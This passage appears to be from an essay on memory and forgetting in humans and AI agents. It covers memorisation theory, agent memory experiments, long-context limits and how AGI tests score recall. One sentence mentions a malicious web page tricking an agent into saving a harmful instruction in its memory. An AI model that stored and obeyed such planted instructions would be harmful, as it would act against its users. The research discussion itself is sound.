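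Among the 1,000 examples, about 74 unusual types and 99 freak types will appear exactly once. Memorising the right tray for the 74 is worthwhile, because those types will make up about 7.4% of future letters. If the system hadn't memorised them, it would guess and get half of those letters wrong, adding 3.7 percentage points to its error rate. Memorising the 99 freaks is almost useless, since together they will make up only 0.1% of future letters. But the system has seen each of these 173 types only once and can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorise all 173 to get the benefit of the 74.

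Feldman's general result, in its simplest form, is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{number of one-off examples not learned})$$

Here *τ*₁ is the average increase in error from failing to learn an example that appears only once. It depends on how common the rare types are. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 examples from a population in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern. About 17% of the examples would appear only once, and a learner that did not fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

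The learner here memorises the label, such as "legal", not the whole letter. Feldman tests for this by comparing how often a system labels an example correctly when that example was in its training data and when it was not. A large difference means that the system memorised the label. A learner could memorise labels in this sense without being able to quote a single sentence, so the theorem supports keeping rare facts but not verbatim recall.

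Memorising one-off examples also preserves mistakes. *SoK* (2023) explains that during training, a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful example of a rare type. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text have supported the theory, but says it is unclear how far the mathematical results extend to more typical data. Feldman also points to privacy-preserving training, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels. In one study, such training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But private training works partly by adding noise, which could account for some of the loss.

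### When language models stop memorising

Feldman's theorem is about sorting things into categories. For language models, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits. If a sentence takes 200 bits to write down using a good general model of English, but only 50 bits when the trained model is also available, the trained model has memorised 150 bits about that sentence. This method avoids counting general skill as memory, such as when a model that can do arithmetic completes a sum it has never seen.

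They first trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. The amount a model memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers in its weights), however many strings it saw. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings.

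When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their storage capacity. As the amount of training text approached that capacity, they got worse at predicting new text. Beyond it, they memorised less about individual passages and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that a full model has to share information between passages to save space, and that this sharing produces general knowledge.

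Large models are trained on far more text than they can store. The paper mentions one with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the weights cannot contain most of the training text word for word.

This is the best evidence from machines that limited memory encourages generalisation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. The models that ran out of capacity had also seen more text, and more examples usually improve learning. Large capacity doesn't prevent generalisation either. Feldman notes that image classifiers often fit their training examples almost perfectly and still do reasonably well on new ones. His result is compatible with that of Morris and colleagues if a good learner uses shared patterns for common cases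 and memorises rare ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and argues that memorising rare examples helps a model handle new combinations of them.

### Agents that delete and agents that keep everything

An agent with an external store can keep far more than its weights can hold. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for which records to keep. Their three agents answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. Before each task, the agent looked up its records of similar tasks and used them as examples. The figures are the share of tasks done correctly, with the final number of records in brackets.

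| What the agent kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples it started with | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything it did | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Only work that passed a strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| The same, minus records that proved unhelpful | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |

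Agents that kept everything did worst, but mainly because their records included their own mistakes. When a new task resembled an old one, the agents tended to copy the old answer, and if it was wrong, they stored another wrong answer. Marking the wrong answers as mistakes might have avoided the problem without deleting them.

How much deletion helps also depends on how well the records are judged. The strict check compared each piece of work with the known correct answer, which an agent in real use seldom has. When a language model did the checking instead, deleting the records it judged unhelpful reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

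Some agents condense their experience instead of deleting it, which is closer to human gist memory. After each task, a language model rewrites the agent's notes into general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this often harms performance in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). Without any memory, GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles that required working out a rule for changing coloured grids. After ten rounds of rewriting lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, it solved only about 53% of them.

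To find the cause, they varied what the model could do with its notes:

| How the agent handled its experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its lessons after each update | 43.2% |
| Added lessons but never changed or deleted any | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never rewrote any | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records | 76.6% |

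When the notes were faulty, deletion raised accuracy from 50% to 64%, but keeping the original records worked better still. When rewriting lessons, the model made errors such as grouping puzzles that needed different rules or dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied. Spens and Burgess's language model drifted similarly when trained on stories it had rebuilt.

Stronger models had the same problem. When a coding agent using GPT-5.5 managed its own notes, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. These results are evidence against copying human gist memory with current methods, but they don't show that condensing experience is a bad idea in itself. Zhang and colleagues think agents will eventually need to condense experience, because original records accumulate without limit and are hard to combine into new solutions.

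### Too much in view at once

If original records work so well, an agent might put all of them in its context window. The window stores them exactly, so any mistake must come from failing to find the right passage or to use it properly.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested models' ability to retrieve facts separately from their ability to solve problems with them. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems, then asked the model to copy out the facts and the question exactly and, separately, to solve the problem. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy at answering them fell by 24%. Performance dropped even when the filler was blank space or when the researchers blocked the model from attending to it.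 Asking GPT-4o to repeat the relevant facts just before answering, which in effect turned a long problem into a short one, improved its results by up to 4%.

Larger models in the same study often lost much less, and later studies also show wide variation:

- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy, and most models invented more answers.
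- *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) gave four models up to 20,000 social-media posts at once, at which point their accuracy was only about 50 to 53%. GPT-5's precision stayed near 95%, which suggests that it mostly overlooked things rather than misreading them.
- *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers, all lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens.
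- *FronTalk* (2026) reports that a shorter context could improve Claude-4-Sonnet's performance in long web-design conversations, while GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro coped fairly well with long ones.

In the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than 4 points.

When the office system fails to quote the March e-mail, the remedy depends on what went wrong. If the system never saved the text, only saving more would help. If the search missed the e-mail, deleting similar messages might help, though so would a better search. If the model was given the e-mail and still misquoted it, the remedy is to give the model less text at a time, which doesn't require deleting anything from the archive.

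### An experiment that could decide

*Elements of Episodic Memory* (2024), by the philosophers Boyle and Blomkvist, proposes using artificial agents to test rival theories of what episodic memory does, though it says more work is needed to validate the approach. An agent's memory is easier to control than a person's, since researchers can give two copies of the same agent identical experiences and change only what each one keeps.

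To find out whether deletion itself helps, researchers could run four copies of one agent through a year of simulated office work:

1. One keeps everything and uses the best available search.
2. One deletes records for good according to a rule, such as removing those that have proved unhelpful.
3. One applies the same rule but only hides the records, and can bring them back when a question calls for them.
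4. One deletes the same number of records at random.

All four would need the same amount of computation per task, including any used for searching. The tests should include routine work, unfamiliar problems, and surprise questions about details that had seemed unimportant.

If hiding records worked as well as deleting them for routine and unfamiliar work, and better for the surprise questions, deletion would only be saving storage. If deleting records led to better results on unfamiliar problems, forgetting would help in a way that ranking can't. None of the agent experiments described above makes this full comparison. Xiong and colleagues did not include an agent that hid its bad records, and Li and Li did not include one that permanently deleted outdated facts.

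One reason to expect hiding records to work better than deleting them is that an agent with a full archive can always act as if a record were missing. Deletion could work better only if searching the larger archive took too much computation or led to more mistakes.

Researchers would need a separate experiment for weights, because a model can't ignore part of its training as easily as it can ignore a file. They could train models of the same size on the same text, limit how much some of them memorise about individual passages, and compare their performance on common and rare cases. Richards and Frankland's hypothesis predicts that a moderate limit would improve performance on new cases, while Feldman's theorem predicts that it would reduce accuracy on rare ones.

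## How tests of AGI score memory

A test of AGI has to specify how good a system's memory must be, which a definition can leave open. For example, the test's designers have to decide how many words of a list the system must remember and whether it may look at its notes. Two groups of researchers have made such decisions in detail and reached different answers.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures an AI system against a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, such as mathematics and visual processing, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on test scores. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Three of the ten concern memory: working memory, long-term storage (what a system keeps from new experience), and long-term retrieval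 (how quickly and accurately it recalls what it knows).

### Ten points for storage

Most of the dispute about perfect recall falls under long-term storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into three parts.

| Part of storage | Share of total score | What a system might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | 4% | Name a face or voice it met earlier, apply a user's preferences without a reminder, carry out a procedure when given its name |
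| Meaningful memory | 3% | Give the main points of a 3,000-word story or a film, say which of two topics came up first |
| Verbatim memory | 3% | Reproduce a phone number or a limerick, list a set of words, redraw a diagram |

The examiner switches off external tools such as internet search and asks the questions in a new session, so that the original material is no longer in the context window. Many items also require a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences", and a few require a week's worth. Measuring the delay in experience makes sense for software, since two days of waiting would be a weak test of a system that did nothing in the meantime.

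Graders check the story for plot points, motives and themes and ignore the wording, so gist memory is enough. The verbatim items require exact reproduction, but only of short things that the examiner presented a few days earlier. None of them tests recall of anything like the supplier's e-mail that the manager asked about, which was nine months old and buried in a year's worth of messages. A system could therefore score 100% without near-perfect recall.

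### Fourteen words out of fifteen

One verbatim item has a numerical pass mark. The system sees a set of 10 to 20 words and later has to list them with at least 90% recall and 90% precision. Recall in this sense is the share of the original words that the system lists, and precision is the share of its listed words that really were in the set. Suppose the set has 15 words, and the system lists *c* correct words and *w* wrong ones:

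$$\frac{c}{15} \ge 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; c \ge 13.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{c}{c+w} \ge 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; w \le \frac{c}{9}$$

The system has to give at least 14 of the words. If it gives exactly 14, it may add one wrong word (14 right out of 15 is 93%) but not two (14 out of 16 is 87.5%).

Psychologists give people nearly the same task. In the Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test, an examiner reads out 15 unrelated words and asks the person to repeat as many as they can. They do this five times with the same list, and the examiner asks for the words again after a delay. Alviarez-Schulze, Cattaneo and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and Normative Data of the Spanish Version*, tested 602 healthy volunteers in Spain aged 41 to 65, and telephoned 251 of them a week later. The volunteers averaged 17 years of education, so they represent well-educated adults reasonably well. Studer, Heinemann and colleagues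 (2024), in *Forgetting is comparable between healthy young and old people*, tested 236 adults aged 18 to 77. Landry, Rouleau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of the Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test and Logical Memory Subtest*, tested 124 healthy adults aged 18 to 55 and questioned them again after about two weeks.

| When people recalled the list | Average, out of 15 words | Study |
|---|---|---|
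| At once, after one hearing | 6.3 | Alviarez-Schulze and colleagues |
| About 25 minutes after five hearings | 11.4 | Alviarez-Schulze and colleagues |
| 30 minutes after five hearings | 13.0 (aged 18–29) to 9.3 (60 and over) | Studer and colleagues |
| One week later | 6.2 to 7.6, depending on what people knew about the call | Alviarez-Schulze and colleagues |
| One week later | 10.4 (aged 18–29) to 6.2 (60 and over) | Studer and colleagues |
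| About two weeks later | 4.2 to 6.6, depending on age and sex | Landry and colleagues |

After a single hearing, none of the 602 Spanish volunteers recalled more than 13 words. Recalling 14 words after five hearings and a wait of less than half an hour would put someone with at least 16 years of education between the 70th and 90th percentiles for their age and sex. A week later, the average volunteer remembered about half of what the AGI test requires. The volunteers gave only about 0.7 wrong words each, so roughly nine in ten of their words were right, which is close to the precision the test requires.

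Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how many times the system sees the words, and anybody could learn 15 words with enough repetition. But even after five hearings, most well-educated adults would probably fall short of the mark two days later, so this item is harder than the test's own definition requires. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their list of limitations, where they explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. People can reach the mark, since at least three of the Spanish volunteers recalled 14 or 15 words after a week, but it is unknown whether any of those three could also pass all the other items, from calculus to sketching. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed the Google DeepMind framework, criticize earlier efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human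 performance.

The story item fits human memory better. Landry and colleagues also read participants two short stories and scored how many details they retold. Between the half-hour test and the two-week test, people kept 68 to 77% of their story score, depending on age and sex, but only 45 to 52% of their word-list score. The comparison is rough because people heard the stories once or twice and the list five times, but they still kept a larger share of the meaningful material.

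### Missing the mark by three points

Only a score of 100% signifies AGI. A system that passes everything except the verbatim items scores 97%, and one that fails only the items on sets of words and pictures scores 99%, so neither qualifies. On a strict reading, a system could fail to qualify because it listed 13 words instead of the required 14.

Because the pass mark is 100%, a system must get full marks on every item, and the weights affect only how close it seems to AGI. The argument for perfect recall also allows no exceptions, but it sets each requirement at the level of the best human alive, while Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the level of a proficient adult. They also warn against relying on the total score and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. For example, they say a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term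 storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that adding up the points is itself the mistake, because it lets strengths make up for missing abilities. In human beings, Fourati argues, abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness in one should drag down the whole score. The proposed measure replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

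$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of abilities, *s*ᵢ is the score on each one, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest ability counts. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores' product. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's overall measure is the average of the results for all *p* between −1 and 1.

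The system that failed only the verbatim items has 100% on nine abilities and 70% on storage, since it earned seven of the ten points there:

$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{9 \times 100 + 70}{10} = 97.0$$

$$\text{geometric: } \left(100^9 \times 70\right)^{1/10} \approx 96.5$$

$$\text{harmonic: } \frac{10}{\frac{9}{100} + \frac{1}{70}} \approx 95.9$$

Fourati's measure comes to about 96.5, so for this system the stricter method hardly matters. It matters much more as storage gets worse.

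| What the system can store | Storage score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything but exact wording and designs | 70 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Associations only | 40 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 87.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 90.0 | 25.1 | almost 0 |

The last row depends on the number used in place of a zero score. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero however good the other nine scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The table uses one millionth of full marks. With one thousandth, the geometric mean would be 50 instead of 25.

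Another choice affects verbatim memory directly. In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each ability, to its component skills. If we do that to storage, with full marks for associative and meaningful memory and zero for verbatim memory, the storage score falls from 70 to 1.6:

$$100 \times 1^{0.4} \times 1^{0.3} \times (10^{-6})^{0.3} \approx 1.6$$

The geometric mean of all ten abilities then drops from 96.5 to about 66. So the same failure can look trivial or crippling, depending on whether verbatim memory is a minor part of storage or essential to the rest of it, and arithmetic can't settle which it is. Fourati's reason for penalizing a weak ability heavily is that other abilities depend on it, but there is little sign that they depend on remembering exact wording. Nobody would expect the students in Kuhbandner's experiment to reason worse because they forgot a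 book's wording.

### Measuring against a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system against people rather than against a fixed pass mark. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, including memory, they would then report the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system that listed 12 of the 15 words after five presentations and a short wait would score slightly above the average Spanish volunteer.

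A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each, which is close to the typical-adult standard. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues mention a harder target, equalling the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to measure. Even that target would probably leave out the people who matter most to the argument for perfect recall, those with highly superior autobiographical memory, because they are so rare that a sample of a few thousand adults would be unlikely to include one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture everything humans can do.

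The tests also score a system by what it accomplishes, not by how it works. They don't separate long-term from short-term memory, because these are mechanisms of the human brain and may not exist in a machine. Instead, they measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. On those three measures, a system that kept everything and could find it would beat every human in the comparison sample.

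But the framework also lists forgetting as an ability. Burnell and colleagues describe it as removing "outdated, wrong, or irrelevant information from memory", by compressing or deleting memories, and say it matters for efficient storage and retrieval. A system that never deletes anything seems to fail this item.

Whether a system that keeps everything would fail depends on how the examiner turns the description into a task. Searching the archive for old records would test the mechanism, which Burnell and colleagues say they want to ignore. If the examiner checked only whether the system answers with the current fact, a system like Li and Li's, which hides outdated facts without deleting them, could pass. Keeping everything might still slow its answers. Burnell and colleagues want examiners to measure speed too, but separately from the ten faculties.

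In the experiment by Santangelo and colleagues, people still recognised most of the words they had been told to forget. So if a test scored forgetting on command, a machine could match the typical adult while still remembering most of what it was told to forget.

The framework describes abilities but does not include such a test, leaving the tasks for later. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where they thought good tests were scarcest. The five included learning but not memory.

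Hendrycks and colleagues include no test item for forgetting, but they do test updating. In one example, a user mentions a new job or a new weight, and after a week's worth of further experience the system has to use the new fact, not the old one. A system could keep both facts without losing points, as long as it used the right one. It would lose points on the word list if it mixed in words from other lists, and the more lists it remembered, the more words it could mix in.

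### Whether notes count as memory

The two frameworks differ most on external memory. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools.

It can be hard to say what switching off the tools would mean. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that keeps an index of lasting knowledge in one file and writes a log of each day in another. When the agent wants to remember something, it calls a search function, and technically that function is a tool. With tools off, the agent would remember nothing from earlier sessions. With tools on, it might pass most of the storage items. (It would still struggle with the manager's question, because it deletes each daily log after 50 days. A log from March would be gone by the end of May.)

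Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on long context windows or database search a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover up a weakness. In their view, feeding a system its whole history in a long context window is inefficient and expensive, and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They argue that searching a database hides two problems. The model can't reliably retrieve what its weights already contain, and it has no lasting memory of its own experience that updates as things change. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

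*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) makes this argument most fully. It compares an external store to a diary. Someone who writes down a lesson benefits only when they open the diary at the right page, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. An agent that only adds to its notes starts every session with the same weights, so it remains a novice however many notes it collects. Notes can also carry an attack into later sessions, for example if a malicious web page tricks the agent into saving a harmful instruction.

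They support the comparison with a theorem about combining things. Suppose an office uses 100 standard contract clauses, and a house rule determines what happens when any two appear together. That makes 4,950 pairs. A system with an external store answers correctly whenever the store holds an example of the pair in question. For other pairs the model has to work out the answer from similar examples, and suppose it is right 60% of the time. To be right 90% of the time overall, it needs a share *x* of the pairs in its store, where

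$$x + 0.6\,(1 - x) \ge 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; x \ge 0.75$$

That means 3,713 stored examples. A system that learned the rule by training its weights might need far fewer, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many pairs there are. The gap disappears if the model can reach 90% on unfamiliar pairs from the examples it retrieves. It can also disappear if somebody writes down the rule, so that the model only has to apply it. Xu and colleagues accept both limits.

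Their theorem is about learning a skill, however, and remembering an e-mail isn't a skill. In their own table of memory types, they place an agent's episodic memory in the external store. They also think the store is often the better place for information that changes, or that someone may need to inspect or delete. Their argument is therefore a reason to test separately whether a system has learned from experience, but not to ignore the store when testing whether the system can recall what happened in March.

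Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons for testing the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone wouldn't predict how the system performs in use. They add that the brain has specialised parts too. But they acknowledge that if a system may search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures memory for history. At minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

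In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a notebook someone always carries and trusts can be part of that person's memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a mathematical version of the related idea that an agent's surroundings can serve as memory. They define an artifact as a current observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded down knows that she has seen that page before. The researchers prove that when a history of observations contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one earlier observation from its record and predict what comes next equally well.

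They also ran simulations in which simple learning programs searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. A program that could see the shortest path marked on the grid, and had 16 adjustable numbers for each possible move, earned more reward than one with 64 and no path. The researchers drew that path themselves, which makes it more like a signpost than a memory, but Martin and colleagues report a similar effect when the agent leaves the path behind as it moves. The simulations show that marks in the world can replace some internal memory, but they can't settle the two sides' disagreement about whether those marks belong to the agent.

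People on both sides cite studies of whether agents do better by looking up past experience or by having it trained into their weights, but these studies can't settle what counts as memory. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports that letting an agent look up past experience, with its weights unchanged, raised its success rate by 34 percentage points. In the paper's preregistered comparison, looking up experience beat training it into the weights by 23 points. Xu and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result, in which agents did better when their reflections were trained into the weights, especially on unfamiliar types of question. The best method seems to depend on the task.

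For tests of recall, a fair comparison matters more than where the information is stored. If the AI system may keep a file and the person may keep a notebook, both will list all 15 words, and the item measures nothing. If neither may take notes, the item measures what Hendrycks and colleagues intended. The comparison is misleading if only one side has notes. A sensible compromise would be to count a store as part of the system's memory if it comes with the system and the system fills it from its own experience, to give people the same help, and to publish a second score with the store switched off. Items that allow notes would then have to be harder than a word list. They could test whether the system notices, without prompting, that a new contract contradicts an old letter in its files.

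### A test for each position

Neither framework was designed to settle whether AGI needs perfect recall. The two sides of that debate would write quite different tests to settle it.

| What the test covers | If AGI must have perfect recall | If selective memory is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Any passage from any day, word for word and without warning | Short or important wording that the system had reason to keep, such as a phone number |
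| Gist | Also needed, since a perfect copy doesn't prove understanding | The main points of events from weeks or months ago, about as fully as an adult would give them |
| Updating | The current fact and every earlier version | The current fact, and earlier ones only if they still matter |
| Discarding | Nothing, because any loss is a failure | Old material doesn't spoil new answers |
| Admitting a gap | Correct only for things the system never encountered | Correct whenever the memory is gone |

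No examiner could fully confirm the first kind of exact recall, because that would mean asking about everything. In practice, the examiner would test passages picked at random. If a system reproduced 300 of them without a mistake, the examiner could be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of the rest, because a system with a 1% failure rate would get all 300 right only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

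Both frameworks already cover the last row of the table. Burnell and colleagues list metacognition, which includes a system's knowledge of its own mental processes, as a separate faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues give a system four points if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of a standard set of factual questions without using tools. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. Some of their storage items test for the same thing, for example by showing the system a face it has never seen.

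How a test scores "I don't remember" affects what a system will do. If a wrong answer and an admission both earn nothing, a system that wants points should always guess. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A system that is right with probability *q* gains on average by answering only if

$$q - 3(1 - q) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q > 0.75$$

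A larger penalty would make it even more cautious. Under such a rule, an office system could report what the supplier wanted in March, admit that it no longer had the exact words, and lose no points on a test of selective memory. It would fail a test of perfect recall, and if it made up a plausible e-mail instead, it would fail both tests.

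## What AI systems remember now, and how the requirement changes forecasts

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues ran their test on GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and GPT-5, which was then new. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term storage. Very little of the improvement came from memory.

| Ability | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
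| Long-term storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| The other seven abilities | 70 | 21 | 49 |

GPT-5 earned 70% of the points for the other seven abilities but only 27% for memory. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the test, and Laura Hiscott explain the losses in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that models' working memory for text already equalled or exceeded a person's, and that models struggled mainly with pictures and sound. GPT-5 lost retrieval points because it made things up. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that models answer without the internet, it gave false answers to more than 30%, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. GPT-5 scored zero for storage because its weights stayed fixed after training, so each session began with no trace of the earlier ones.

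### Memory features in 2026

Companies now offer agents a memory that lasts between sessions, usually by adding an external store rather than changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a May workshop for developers, showed how to attach such a store to a Claude agent, which otherwise loses what it has learned when a session closes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a ready-made version, in which memories are files that several agents can share. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. Human memory keeps no such log, which would have let Piaget trace his memory of the kidnapping to his nurse's story.

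Memory systems differ in how much of the original they keep. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) describes one system, Mem0, that has a model pick out separate facts from each new turn of a conversation and then drops the original wording. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, summarises past sessions once they have gone idle.

Kumar favours keeping everything. In December 2026 he reported that an agent that could search its own event log, and query it like a database, matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that its advantage grew with more intelligent models. He attributes this to other systems discarding details before anyone knows which will matter, whereas an agent with a full log can decide what to ignore after seeing the question. Hatchery, the company that published his post, has an interest in the result because the post also proposes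 a memory design built on such a log. But Li and Li's experiments also favour keeping the details, since condensing the material in advance lowered accuracy.

Those benchmarks measure retrieval from an external store, not whether remembering the past makes an agent better at its work. The evidence on that is less favourable. A software developer reports in *Agentics* (theahura, 2026) that letting agents search transcripts of their earlier sessions did not help with programming tasks, as long as the agents had other sources of context. The report is more believable because the developer's company had built a product on the opposite assumption. The two findings are compatible, because the answer to a question about an old conversation is in the log, while a programmer can usually find what matters in the current code.

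Outdated records can be worse than no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study of how agents perform after facts change. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Choosing, finding and learning

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a different problem for agents that write notes, which must decide what is worth remembering before they know what comes next. Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) describes an experiment in which an older model saved 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. (机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives nine instead of 10.) The newer model saved plans and rules that it had tested, and left out what it could already see. Because the models differed as well as the notes, the comparison can't show that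 keeping fewer notes caused the better result. Instructions matter too. In one experiment, an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when researchers told it more explicitly how to manage its notes.

An agent can store the right note and still fail to retrieve it. Lorica also discusses Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve through experience. One agent framework had stored a rule for every puzzle that came back, but it chose six memory entries before seeing each task. The right rule was available on 154 of these returns but reached the agent on only 40, about a quarter. Tulving and Pearlstone found the same gap between storage and retrieval in their high-school students.

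Some systems try to repair their notes between sessions, which developers call dreaming. In one experiment Lorica describes, an agent kept going the wrong way because one of its notes gave the wrong location, and only a review between sessions corrected the error. Whether strong models need dreaming is disputed. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic found it a powerful way to build a useful memory, but Kumar found that it added nothing for strong models that could search their logs.

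Organised notes seem to help when an answer is spread over many documents. On questions about company mergers, agents that could only search the documents satisfied 73% of the graders' criteria, while agents with an organised wiki satisfied 87%. Exact wording can also help. In a contract task, several agents updating one shared table overwrote each other's work and kept only 41 of the 57 facts they needed. When they rebuilt it with a page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, they kept all 57. The new layout also stopped the overwriting, so the quotations may explain only part of the improvement.

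None of these features changes the model itself. Anthropic uses "agent memory" to mean knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions, and 机器之心 notes that this excludes changes to the weights. Such features would therefore do little to raise the storage score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, where the examiner switches off external tools.

Training the weights on experience might raise that score, and early results are promising. Lorica describes an experiment in which a 9-billion-parameter model trained on guidance from a stronger one. When two users shared the same learner, its success rate on puzzles it had never seen rose from about 18% to 62%. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the agent framework rather than from better general problem-solving. Large companies are working on the problem too, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents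 a way for language models to retain knowledge during continual learning.

A machine with a log already recalls exact text better than any human with a well-documented memory. It can reproduce an ordinary document years later without advance preparation, which Kim Peek is the only person said to have done. As Xu and colleagues argued, it is weaker at turning what happened into skill.

### What a lifetime of records would cost

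A complete record of a human life sounds like an enormous engineering project, but the difficulty depends on what the record contains. Suppose a camera saved one image of one megabyte every second for 80 years, day and night:

$$80 \times 365.25 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds} \times 1 \text{ MB} \approx 2.5 \text{ petabytes}$$

Now suppose the record holds only words. A person who heard, read or spoke 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, for all 16 waking hours would get through 144,000 words a day. At six bytes a word, including the space after it, 80 years would take

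$$144{,}000 \times 6 \text{ bytes} \times 365.25 \times 80 \approx 25 \text{ gigabytes}$$

The text is a hundred-thousandth of the size of the pictures, and even that is an overestimate, since nobody takes in or produces words nonstop while awake. The text figure is still about 140 times as much as Landauer estimated a person retains over a lifetime.

The cost estimates use round prices of $25 a terabyte to buy disks and 2 cents a gigabyte per month to rent cloud storage. Real prices vary with the supplier and the year.

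| | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.5 petabytes | 25 gigabytes |
| Buying the disks | $63,000 | 63 cents |
| Renting cloud storage | $50,000 a month | 50 cents a month |

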